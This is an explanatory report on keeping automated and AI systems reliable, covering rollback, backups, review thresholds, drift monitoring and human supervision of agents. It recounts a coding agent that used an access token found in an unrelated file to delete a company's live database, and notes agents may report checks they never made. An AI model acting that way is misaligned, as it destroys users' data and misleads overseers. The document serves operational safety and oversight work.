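Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those coming in, and no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a position limit of $2 million, which the firm passed in about one second if its positions grew at a steady rate. But Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. Its main monitoring tool relied on people to watch it, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an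 internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them.

This was an ordinary rule-based system, and its failure was obvious. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the opening but could not quickly tell where they came from. Knight lacked a fallback that would halt trading automatically based on its capital limits, and guidance on when staff should disconnect the router. Disconnecting it would have left some customers' orders unfilled, a small harm by comparison. Knight knew how to build such a halt, because one of its trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies.

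### Undoing a change or an action

Knight's staff tried a rollback, meaning a return to an earlier version, by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the reused flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too and the losses grew. The old version was no longer safe because the orders it received had changed.

The retailer could make a similar mistake by restoring last month's model while keeping this month's refund policy and payment tool. It should save the model, instructions, policy and tool settings as one version, and practise restoring that version on copied requests before every release.

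Rolling back software doesn't undo the actions it has already taken. *Task-State Governance* (2026) distinguishes reversible actions from compensatable ones, whose effects a second action can offset, and irreversible ones, such as a completed financial settlement. For example, a cancellation message compensates for a mistaken notification, although the recipient may already have acted on the notification. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends classifying actions this way in advance and requiring explicit authorization for those that can't be compensated.

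*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes how software can undo a task with several steps by keeping a list of compensating actions and carrying them out in reverse order. Suppose the agent closes a return case, withdraws the customer's loyalty points and schedules a payment. To undo this, it cancels the payment, restores the points and reopens the case. If the retailer holds every payment for an hour, the whole sequence can be reversed during that hour.

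*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how a simple restore to an earlier point can make an agent repeat an action that has already taken effect. If the refund agent crashes at one o'clock and an engineer restores its memory from noon, it may pay that hour's refunds again. A separate payment record that the restore leaves untouched would prevent this. The survey also found that researchers had built many rollback mechanisms but had almost never measured how well they work.

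*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) covers 50 systems for running agents, most of them coding agents. Of 128 public reports of someone using a recovery feature on real work, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, and the rest were unclear. Resuming from a saved point fully worked in 1 of 27 reports, and rollback in 1 of 15. One user's "undo" command also erased changes the user had made by hand. Logs did better, with 7 full recoveries in 25 reports and no failures, because they let people work out what had happened and repair it. None of the 38 systems in practical use could compensate for an agent's actions in outside systems.

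These figures can't be read as failure rates, because for 98 of the 128 reports the only evidence from users was complaints on the software site GitHub, where people write mainly when something breaks. The reports do show that a rollback feature can work as designed and still leave the user with a loss, so it is worth testing the feature before relying on it.

### Backups and the PocketOS deletion

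PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms, lost its live database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. Its founder, Crane, described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it encountered a mismatch in login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file to send one command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume contained the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

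Railway's programming interface required no confirmation before deleting the volume. The backups Crane was relying on were in the same volume and were deleted with it, so the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

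Railway gives a different account of the backups. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site for disasters. Crane confirmed that the data had been recovered in a post of 27 April, quoted in Tom's Hardware (2026), *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Both writers had an interest in the story, Crane as an angry customer and Abdelwahab on the supplier's side, but they agree about the command and its immediate effect.

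The missing fallback was a delay before permanent deletion. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo the same action, but the route the agent took did not. Railway has since added the delay there. PocketOS also lacked a recent backup outside the volume that it could restore without Railway's help. Keeping a backup with the original exposes both to a common-cause failure. Railway's *Backups* documentation still included the warning "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" in December 2026. The payment records and emails were useful because the deletion could not affect them.

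A separate backup may also fail. In 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, accidentally deleted files from the company's live database. *A Backup You Haven't Restored Is Just a Hypothesis* (Tokar, 2026) recounts that several of GitLab's backup systems then proved unusable, and that the company recovered most of the data from a six-hour-old copy made for testing. The retailer can find out in advance whether its backups work by restoring one to a spare system every month, checking that the previous day's refunds are there, and recording how long the restore took.

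### A manual process that still works

Companies often name "manual processing" as their fallback without checking whether they have enough staff. At three minutes each, 10,000 refund requests a day take 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour days. A team of ten can decide 1,600 a day. If the rule program settles 6,000 straightforward requests, 4,000 are left for the team, and the queue grows by 2,400 a day. Knowing this, the retailer can decide in advance whom to serve first and what to tell the rest.

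People also need practice. Bainbridge observed that skills deteriorate when operators stop using them and suggested some hands-on work in every shift. The refund team could decide 100 randomly chosen requests a day without seeing the agent's answer, which would take the team a combined five hours.

The rule program needs similar care. If the retailer shortens its return period from 30 days to 14 but updates only the agent's policy document, the program will apply the old limit when it takes over. Running the program alongside the agent on a few hundred requests a week, with its payments switched off, would reveal such differences.

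### When to pass a case on

A system abstains when it declines to decide a case and passes it to a fallback, which may be a person or another process. The system keeps working, and the fallback handles only the cases that the system is likely to get wrong. Chow's rule gives the point at which passing a case on becomes worthwhile.

Let p be the chance that the agent is wrong about a request, L the cost of a wrong decision and c the cost of a review. If the agent decides, the expected cost of error is pL. If a reviewer who never makes mistakes decides, the cost is c. The retailer should pass the request on when

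pL > c, or p > c/L.

With L = $100 and c = $5, the threshold is a 5% chance of error. Reviewers do make mistakes, however. If they are wrong in a share e of the cases they receive, a review really costs c + eL, and the rule becomes

p > c/L + e.

With e = 2%, a review costs $7 and the threshold rises to 7%. Reviewers will probably make more mistakes on doubtful requests than on typical ones. If they get 10% of the doubtful ones wrong, the threshold is 15%.

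The threshold also depends on the request. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the review cost in the rule vary from case to case, and the cost of an error can vary too. With the same reviewers, the threshold is 27% for a $20 error and 2.5% for a $1,000 error. It never falls below the reviewers' own error rate, because at that point a review adds cost without reducing errors.

A single fixed confidence threshold does not account for the relative costs of reviews and errors. *From Craft to Constitution* gives an example in which a language model judges an agent's work, and the agent pauses for human review unless the model's confidence is above 0.9. That threshold is right only if a review, including the cost of the reviewer's mistakes, costs a tenth as much as an error by the agent.

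### The trade-off between coverage and error

Coverage is the share of cases that a system decides itself. Suppose the agent can estimate its chance of error accurately, and the day's requests fall into five groups:

| Chance of error | Requests | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8,000 | 40 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 20 |
| 6% | 500 | 30 |
| 20% | 400 | 80 |
| 30% | 100 | 30 |

The next table shows what happens as the retailer sends more groups to reviewers, starting with the most doubtful. Each review costs $5, each error costs $100, and reviewers are wrong 2% of the time.

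| Passed to staff | Coverage | Agent's errors | Error rate on cases it decides | Reviewers' errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 200 | 2.0% | 0 | $20,000 |
| 100 | 99% | 170 | 1.7% | 2 | $17,700 |
| 500 | 95% | 90 | 0.9% | 10 | $12,500 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 60 | 0.7% | 20 | $13,000 |
| 2,000 | 80% | 40 | 0.5% | 40 | $18,000 |
| All | 0% | 0 | None decided | 200 | $70,000 |

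Sending reviewers the 500 requests whose chance of error is above 7% is cheapest, and it cuts total errors from 200 to 100. Sending them another 500 reduces the agent's own errors but raises the total cost. If reviewers never made mistakes, the threshold would be 5% and sending them 1,000 requests would be cheapest, at $11,000.

All of this depends on how well the agent's confidence scores separate its right decisions from its wrong ones. If the scores were no better than chance, the 500 requests it passed on would contain about 10 of its errors, and the reviewers would make about 10 of their own. The retailer would spend $2,500 a day on reviews without reducing errors. Some recent models have confidence scores that are close to chance, including Gemini 3.5 Flash on the airline tasks in the tests by Rabanser and colleagues.

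### Confident mistakes on unfamiliar cases

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, which is impossible in practice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that the requirement is slightly less strict, because the system only has to place each case on the correct side of the threshold. If the threshold is 7%, the decision is the same whether the true chance of error is 1% or 4%.

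For unfamiliar cases, the classifier's estimated chance of error can be far below the review threshold when the real chance is far above it. Suppose the retailer starts selling electric bicycles and receives 300 claims about batteries, which were absent from the classifier's training data. The classifier gives each claim a 0.5% chance of error, but its real error rate on them is 30%. It passes none of them on for review and makes about 90 mistakes, rather than the one or two its estimates imply. Those mistakes cost $9,000, while reviewing all 300 claims would have cost $2,100. Lowering the threshold from 7% to 1% would not have caught any of them.

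*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a more general theoretical reason for this. It shows that the best rule for rejecting cases can be written in terms of the distance between the model's estimated probabilities and the true ones. Nobody can observe that distance for a new request. Past results are a reasonable guide to it for familiar requests, but there are none for the first battery claims.

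Attackers can cause confident mistakes. Nesti and colleagues describe how tiny changes to an image can make a neural network give a wrong answer with very high confidence. People who make false refund claims can cause such mistakes more crudely, by varying their stories.

The decision to abstain therefore needs evidence besides the model's confidence. Nesti and colleagues mention, but did not test, detectors that flag a new input if it looks too different from the training data. Such a detector may still miss a battery claim that reads like an ordinary complaint about a faulty appliance. A written rule is more dependable for known changes. The retailer knows when it starts selling a new type of product, so it can send the first few hundred claims about it to staff however confident the model is.

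## Monitoring for faults and drift

The retailer knows when it starts selling electric bicycles and can prepare its refund system. Other changes come without notice, and only monitoring will reveal them. Companies often monitor whether a service is running and assume this also covers whether its decisions are right.

### A healthy service with wrong decisions

Engineers usually monitor a service by its response times, error messages and the number of requests it answers. These measures reveal many faults in conventional programs without anyone having to judge the output, because such programs tend to stop or report an error when something breaks. For example, if a delivery date is missing, the program cannot calculate how many days have passed, so it logs an error. Other faults, such as a wrong formula typed by a developer, can produce incorrect results without triggering an error.

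A classifier scores any input in the right format. Suppose a software update starts sending order values in cents instead of dollars, so that a $40 kettle reaches the classifier as a $4,000 item. The classifier rejects the claim with high confidence, and the dashboard records the request as answered on time. The agent might also write the customer a courteous explanation, and the format of neither output would reveal the mistake.

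Automatic correction can also hide a fault, so Bainbridge recommended that the automatic system itself look for unusual movements in the variables it controls. Suppose the retailer's software adjusts the classifier's threshold every night to keep paying 80% of requests. If convincing false claims increase, the software raises the threshold, and honest customers with slightly odd claims lose their refunds. The share of requests paid stays at 80%, so the retailer should chart the threshold too to detect the change. It should also count how often the agent retries a failed order lookup, because lookups that succeed on the third attempt can hide a failing database.

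### Two kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time that makes past performance a poor guide. If x is a refund request and y is the correct decision, the mix of cases that the retailer faces is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x).

Input drift is a change in P(x), the mix of requests that arrive, as in the television sale described earlier. A change in P(y | x), often called concept drift, means that the right decision for the same request has changed.

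Christmas can cause input drift too. Suppose the classifier gets 11% of claims for gifts wrong and 1% of all other claims, because people claiming for gifts seldom have the order number. If gifts make up 10% of claims, the overall error rate is 2%. When their share rises to 20% after Christmas, the error rate rises to 3%.

As an example of a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, suppose 250 customers a day report that their box arrived empty. The classifier approves all of these claims for payment, and 90% are true. The warehouse then fixes its packing line, which ends most of the genuine cases, just as a story about empty boxes spreads online. The retailer still receives 250 such claims a day in much the same words, but half are now false. Wrong payments rise from 25 to 125 a day, which raises the classifier's overall error rate from 2% to 3%.

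### What each check can detect

Input checks compare today's requests with past ones, output checks compare today's decisions with past ones, and outcome checks compare decisions with the right answers. For inputs, Pan and colleagues suggest watching for changes in embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent text. For outputs, they suggest tracking abstentions, staff overrides and incidents weighted by severity. The table applies the three checks to the faults above.

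| Check | Order values in cents | Twice as many gift claims | False empty-box claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input: order values, types of claim, wording | Detects it almost at once | Detects it within about an hour | Misses it |
| Output: share paid, confidence, cases passed to staff | Detects it if refusals jump | May detect it | Misses it |
| Outcome: staff judge a random sample again | Detects it, with a delay | Takes about a week | Takes about a week, if staff have other evidence |

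Input checks are fast because they use every request and don't require anyone to know the right answer. In a normal hour the retailer receives about 42 gift claims, and a jump to 83 is far outside the usual variation. But the check cannot show whether the change is harmful. A rise in simple claims would set off the same alarm even though it would make the system more accurate.

Only the outcome checks in the table can detect the false empty-box claims. Like any second check, they need evidence the classifier did not use, such as the courier's record of the parcel's weight.

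Pan and colleagues also list errors on sentinel cases as a sign of drift. The retailer could run 200 old requests with settled answers through the system every night. This would reveal a change in the system, such as a supplier's unannounced update to the model, but not a change in the world, because the test would still use the answers staff settled on earlier.

### How many decisions to audit

Suppose the error rate has risen from 2% to 3% and the retailer audits a random sample of decisions. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of cases it needs is approximately

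n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p₀ = 0.02 and p₁ = 0.03, n is about 1,400. The retailer would expect 28 errors in that many cases at the old rate and 42 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at 37.

At 200 audits a day, which take staff ten hours in total, the test takes a week. The system makes 100 extra mistakes a day, or 700 in that week. There is still a one in five chance that the alarm doesn't sound and the mistakes continue.

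| New error rate | Audits needed | Time at 200 a day | Extra wrong decisions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 5,200 | 26 days | 1,300 |
| 3% | 1,400 | 7 days | 700 |
| 4% | 390 | 2 days | 400 |
| 10% | 40 | 5 hours | 160 |

Small rises in the error rate do more damage before anyone notices them, because the number of audits needed to detect a rise grows faster than the daily harm shrinks. Doubling the audits to 400 a day would halve both the detection time and the damage. If each error costs $100, this would save $35,000 when the error rate rises to 3%, but it would add ten hours of work every day, including days when nothing is wrong.

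The calculation assumes that the retailer knows its old error rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from an earlier sample of the same size, each sample needs about 3,000 cases. If auditors notice only half of the wrong decisions, the error rate appears to rise from 1% to 1.5%, and detecting that rise takes about 2,800 audits. Batches of similar errors are less of a problem than they were for daily totals, because a random 2% of decisions will seldom include two from the same batch.

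### Results that arrive late

The retailer can detect the rise within a week only if auditors can settle each case on the day of the decision. If they can't settle a damage claim until the warehouse inspects the returned item 30 days later, detection takes 37 days, and the system makes 3,700 extra mistakes in that time. Doubling the number of audits would shorten the 37 days by only three and a half.

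Checking predictions against outcomes takes longer in credit. If a lender classifies a loan as bad when the borrower defaults within a year, it needs more than a year to complete the check. It can watch for missed first payments instead, but it has to keep checking that these still predict defaults. It should also compare loans of the same age, because the newest borrowers have had the least time to default and their loans will look best in a simple count of defaults so far.

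### Decisions whose results nobody sees

A lender that turns an applicant down never learns whether that person would have repaid. This is the problem of selective labels, in which the system's own decisions determine which outcomes the firm can observe. Employers have the same problem with candidates they reject, and shops with orders they block as fraudulent.

Suppose a lender rejects 400 of its 1,000 monthly applicants because its model predicts that 20% of those 400 would default. If conditions improve and the true rate falls to 6%, the lender loses good customers, but its records show nothing unusual. Retraining doesn't help, because the new data cover only the applicants the old model approved.

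One remedy is for the lender to approve 20 of the 400 rejected applicants each month, chosen at random. If the model is right, four will default. At a loss of $5,000 on each default and a profit of $500 on each of the other 16 loans, the experiment costs $12,000 a month. A year of it provides 240 loans, enough to estimate a 20% default rate to within about five percentage points, though the last of those loans need another year to mature. The experiment also harms borrowers who take loans they can't repay. The lender could limit the exceptions to small loans, or to applicants who narrowly missed approval, but then it would learn little about the rest.

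Refunds are easier because staff can judge a refused claim again from the file. When the file isn't enough, the retailer could pay a random 20 of the day's 2,000 refused claims and ask for the items back. At $50 each, that costs at most $1,000 a day.

The audit also has to include decisions that the system was confident about. Staff already review the 500 doubtful requests that the system passes to them each day, but those results can't be used to estimate its accuracy because they exclude confident mistakes, such as the refusals or payments on electric-bicycle batteries described earlier.

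### Designing the alarms

People can't watch for rare events for long, so Bainbridge left that task to automatic alarms. She then asked who would notice when an alarm stopped working, and her answer included "alarms on alarms". At an error rate of 2%, the retailer's auditors should find about four errors a day among their 200 cases. If the software that collects their findings crashes, the dashboard may show zero, which could be mistaken for a day without errors. A real day with no errors happens about once in 57 days, but the chance of two in a row is only about 1 in 3,200, so two zeros in a row should set off a separate alarm. The retailer can also slip a few decisions it knows to be wrong into the auditors' queue each week to find out how many they catch.

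Bainbridge also cautioned that too many warning lights confuse people. If the retailer tracks 50 measures and tests each one daily with a 5% false-alarm rate, it will get two or three false alarms a day, and staff will soon ignore them. Cutting the rate to 0.1% reduces this to one every 20 days, though real changes then take longer to detect. Testing the same audit results every morning also produces more false alarms than testing them once at the end of the week. Sequential tests account for these repeated looks. Pan and colleagues advise choosing among such methods by weighing the consequences of false alarms against those of late detection.

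They also recommend stronger responses to more severe risks, from extra logging to a pause, human confirmation, a block or isolation of the system. If gift claims double, the business might audit 100 more of them the next morning. If a payment is going to an account that doesn't belong to the customer, the system should stop it automatically and phone an engineer.

### Watching what an agent does

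An agent can reach the right decision by a method it isn't allowed to use, so its owner has to monitor the steps as well as the result. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, lists ordinary mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies among the things monitoring can detect. It warns that many of the techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly.

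The basic record is an action log. Pan and colleagues want it to link each task and system version to the information the agent retrieved, the tools it used, the permissions it needed, any human intervention and the effects outside the system. The retailer can then search the log every night for payments made without a prior identity check. The tools should write the log themselves, because an agent may report a check that it never made.

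Besides the fixed rules that block single actions, a second monitor can look for unusual sequences of ordinary actions. For example, the agent may legitimately change a customer's email address or issue store credit. If it does both within a minute for an account with no recent orders, someone may be stealing from the customer. Pan and colleagues cite studies in which combining rules with sequence monitoring supported quick rollback, though the type and location of a fault were still hard to find from the logs.

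Longer runs and sudden increases in tool errors are useful early signs of faults or drift. If the agent normally takes six steps to settle a request and starts taking nine, something has changed, even if its payments still look right. The agent's written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring because newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing their reasoning down, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

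### From failure report to tested fix

Reliability engineers use a loop called a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, or FRACAS. Staff record each failure, look for its cause, make a change and check whether the change worked. Pan and colleagues want reports about AI systems to include the exposure and the version that was running.

In the Christmas example, a week of 1,400 audits finds 42 errors, about 31 of them on gift claims. An analyst reads those 31 files and finds that the classifier treats a missing order number as a sign of fraud. The retailer starts asking claimants for the code on the gift receipt, and software uses the code to find the order before the classifier decides.

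The retailer should check the fix by auditing gift claims specifically. Confirming that their error rate has fallen from 11% to 5% takes about 140 cases, or seven hours of work, whereas confirming that the overall rate has fallen from 3% back to 2% would take about 1,600. Part of any improvement may also be luck, because firms tend to make changes after an unusually bad week, and the next week is often better anyway. Leaving the old process in place for a random tenth of gift claims would show how much of the improvement came from the fix, but it would also allow some avoidable mistakes.

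Closing the report with "model error, retrained" would skip the analysis. If the retailer retrained the classifier on last month's decisions, the training data would label the wrongly refused gift claims as correct refusals.

### Zillow's forecasts in 2021

Zillow, a US property website, began buying homes in 2018 to repair and resell. It based its offers on forecasts of what each home would sell for three to six months later. On 2 November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business, Zillow Offers, and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It had written down the value of its homes by $304 million that quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. Zillow's *Form 10-K* reports a write-down of $407.9 million for the whole year.

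The market had changed. Fortune (2021) reported Bank of America figures showing that annual growth in the number of homes sold in the $250,000 to $500,000 price range fell from 48% in May to about 3%. In Zillow's *Z Q3 2021 Earnings Call* (2021), the chief financial officer, Allen Parker, explained that the forecasts had lagged behind rapidly rising prices in the first half of the year. Prices then kept rising, but much more slowly. A house with the same features now had a different expected gain, so the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed.

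Zillow also had to wait for homes to resell before it could check its pricing. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032. Zillow's *Exhibit 99.2* shows its stock of homes growing from $0.49 billion to $3.76 billion in nine months, so it had no resale price yet for most of what it had bought. Only about 10% of serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to Zillow. Owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high, so Zillow's pricing errors were probably worse on the homes it bought than on all the homes it priced.

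Zillow's profits were an earlier warning sign. The company aimed to keep its result per home within two percentage points of breaking even. In the second quarter it gained 5.76 points, almost three times the limit, and for the fourth quarter it expected a loss of five to seven points. An unexpected gain is as much a sign of poor forecasting as an unexpected loss. But Zillow had decided after a good first quarter to buy homes faster, and it kept buying.

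Investors who sued Zillow blame its managers more than the market. They allege that after Zillow missed its buying targets, it raised offers between late spring and August by an average of 4% to 8% above the prices its algorithm and analysts had set (*Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc*, U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022). The ruling doesn't establish these allegations, because the judge had to treat them as true when deciding whether the case could continue. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial date in September 2027.

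The result per home swung by nearly 12 points between the second and fourth quarters. If the allegation is true, the higher offers could explain roughly a third to two thirds of that swing, though the comparison is crude because Zillow bought some of the homes before or after the increases. The two explanations also overlap. The investors allege that Zillow had found its models were underestimating price growth. The higher offers may therefore have begun partly as a correction for lagging forecasts and become expensive when growth slowed.

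Zillow also attributed the closure to capacity and operational problems. In October it had stopped signing new purchase contracts because it could not renovate homes fast enough, and the longer a home waits for repairs, the further ahead its price must be forecast. Drift explains the forecasting errors well but the size of the losses less well, because the losses also depended on how many homes Zillow chose to buy while its forecasts were lagging. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, told analysts on the Zillow call that the company could have solved its forecasting problems in most markets. He closed the business because it would have had to grow many times larger to be consistently profitable, and similar errors at that size could have put the whole company at risk.

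## People as supervisors who must take over

Monitoring can show that a system has gone wrong, but a person still has to fix the problem. A supervisor watches an automated system and intervenes when it fails, whereas a reviewer approves or overturns individual decisions. At the retailer, the supervisor would have to notice that the refund agent was misbehaving, stop it, find out what it had done and keep processing refunds in the meantime. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation makes people worse at this job, and researchers now apply the argument to AI agents.

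### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's paper reports no experiment of its own and draws on earlier studies of process plants and aircraft cockpits. The argument has five premises:

1. Designers leave people the tasks they could not automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of jobs, often the difficult ones, and little support for doing them.
2. Unused skills decay. A practised operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has only watched for a long time may have become a novice again. Knowledge fades too, because people recall easily only what they use often.
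3. A person outside the process does not know its current state. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information.
4. People cannot watch for rare events. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't help, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.
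5. A person cannot check in real time a computer that was installed because it decides better. The supervisor can only ask whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough for the job, it is unclear which decisions the supervisor should accept.

Bainbridge concludes that the operator's task is "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", meaning someone who is running the process, not just watching it. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal running.

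The most successful automation may therefore need the most operator training. Operators who deal with alarms every day get practice on the job. If the retailer's agent needs a takeover twice a year and five supervisors share the shifts, each handles one every two and a half years. If engineers improve the agent until it needs a takeover only once every two years, each supervisor handles one a decade.

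### How the premises apply to office work

Current knowledge matters less when a decision can wait. A customer with a disputed parcel can usually wait until the afternoon, and most of what an employee needs to know is in the file. A system-wide fault is harder to deal with. If the agent starts paying some claims twice, the supervisor has to find out when this began, which payments have left the account and which cases are half finished.

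Agents can also act so quickly that a supervisor loses the time office work normally allows for stepping in. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of incidents, includes cases in which an agent completed a consequential action faster than anyone could reasonably react. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. The retailer has time to respond only if it builds in a delay, such as the one-hour hold on payments.

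Some outputs are much easier to check than to produce, which weakens Bainbridge's last premise. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and found that they tended to delegate work they could easily verify. Even so, more than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work. Refunds require both easy and difficult checks. Comparing a payment with the price on the order takes seconds, but deciding whether a vase arrived broken is as hard for the supervisor as for the agent.

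The premise also depends on the computer deciding better than the person. The retailer may use its agent because it is cheaper, and a senior employee with three minutes and the whole file may well judge a claim better. In that case the obstacle is volume, because one supervisor reading 20 decisions an hour gets through only 160 in a working day, or 1.6% of the total. At a 2% error rate, the supervisor would find an error about every two and a half hours, but would find a wrongful payment above $1,000, of which there are five a day, only about once in 100 hours. The half-hour limit may not apply exactly, since reading files is more engaging than watching a dial, but the supervisor would still very rarely see the errors that matter most.

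In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran workshops where experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops explored how participants experienced the task, not how many errors they caught.

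A supervisor also has to know what correct behaviour looks like. Bainbridge suggested displays that show target values, which works for a temperature but not for a customer's honesty. She added that if people must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a pace that they can follow, even if this is less efficient. The retailer's rule-based program could meet that condition, but its classifier has no written criteria for a supervisor to follow.

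Later supervisors may never have done the work by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first people to monitor automated plants relied on skills from years of manual control, and that their successors would lack those skills. In *AI and the ironies of automation*, Friedrichsen extends this concern to office work and notes that the problem is hidden at first because today's supervisors did the job themselves until recently. Someone the retailer hires in 2028 to supervise the agent may never have decided a refund request.

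Bainbridge described monitoring as very boring but very responsible. Supervising several AI agents at once can instead be tiring because it demands too much attention. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports a survey of 1,488 US workers in which 14% of those using AI said it had caused them mental fatigue. People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk, though a survey cannot show that the agents caused the fatigue.

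### Experiments on supervising agents

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people catch a coding agent's mistakes. Each of 36 participants used the agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that the supplied checks caught in two, and had a defect that the checks missed in the other two. The researchers had warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

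Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. The table shows how far they got:

| What participants did | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the required minimum | 65 |
| Looked for problems specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through these stages. Most did check, but they often checked the wrong thing. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants fixed this defect 75% of the time and the hardest one 8%.

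When participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so asking supervisors whether they are sure is a weak safeguard. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern fits Bainbridge's view that a supervisor needs to know the underlying work.

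A visible failure may make people more attentive only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive, since just six people contributed to the second figure. Two thirds of the tasks contained a mistake, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than someone supervising an agent with a 2% error rate. They also knew that nothing depended on the result, and might take more care at work.

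Better displays have helped supervisors less than one might hope. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses the web. In one task, people working with the agent miscalculated how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes in 10 of 12 attempts. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

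Supervisors can still notice problems that agents overlook. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person working with a team of agents caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinate agents' errors. Agents found many problems through code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. But the person made only one of the fixes. A refund supervisor who spots a strange pattern of payments may similarly be unable to repair the system that produced it.

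### Evidence on skill loss

The best-known recent evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, where AI software highlights possible growths on the doctor's screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it in the three months afterwards. The comparison covered 1,443 procedures, but it was not randomized, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. The number of adenomas found per procedure also did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

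A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of similar software. The measure was the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
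| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the software was removed differed significantly from its starting rate. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, so a moderate loss is still possible. In both studies, the doctors also kept performing the examination themselves. The refund team would stop deciding most claims, which is closer to what Bainbridge had in mind.

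There is stronger evidence that people learn less when AI does the work. In a randomized trial by Anthropic, 52 mostly junior software engineers used an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz soon afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. Engineers who left the work to the assistant scored below 40% on average, while those who used it to understand the code scored 65% or more.

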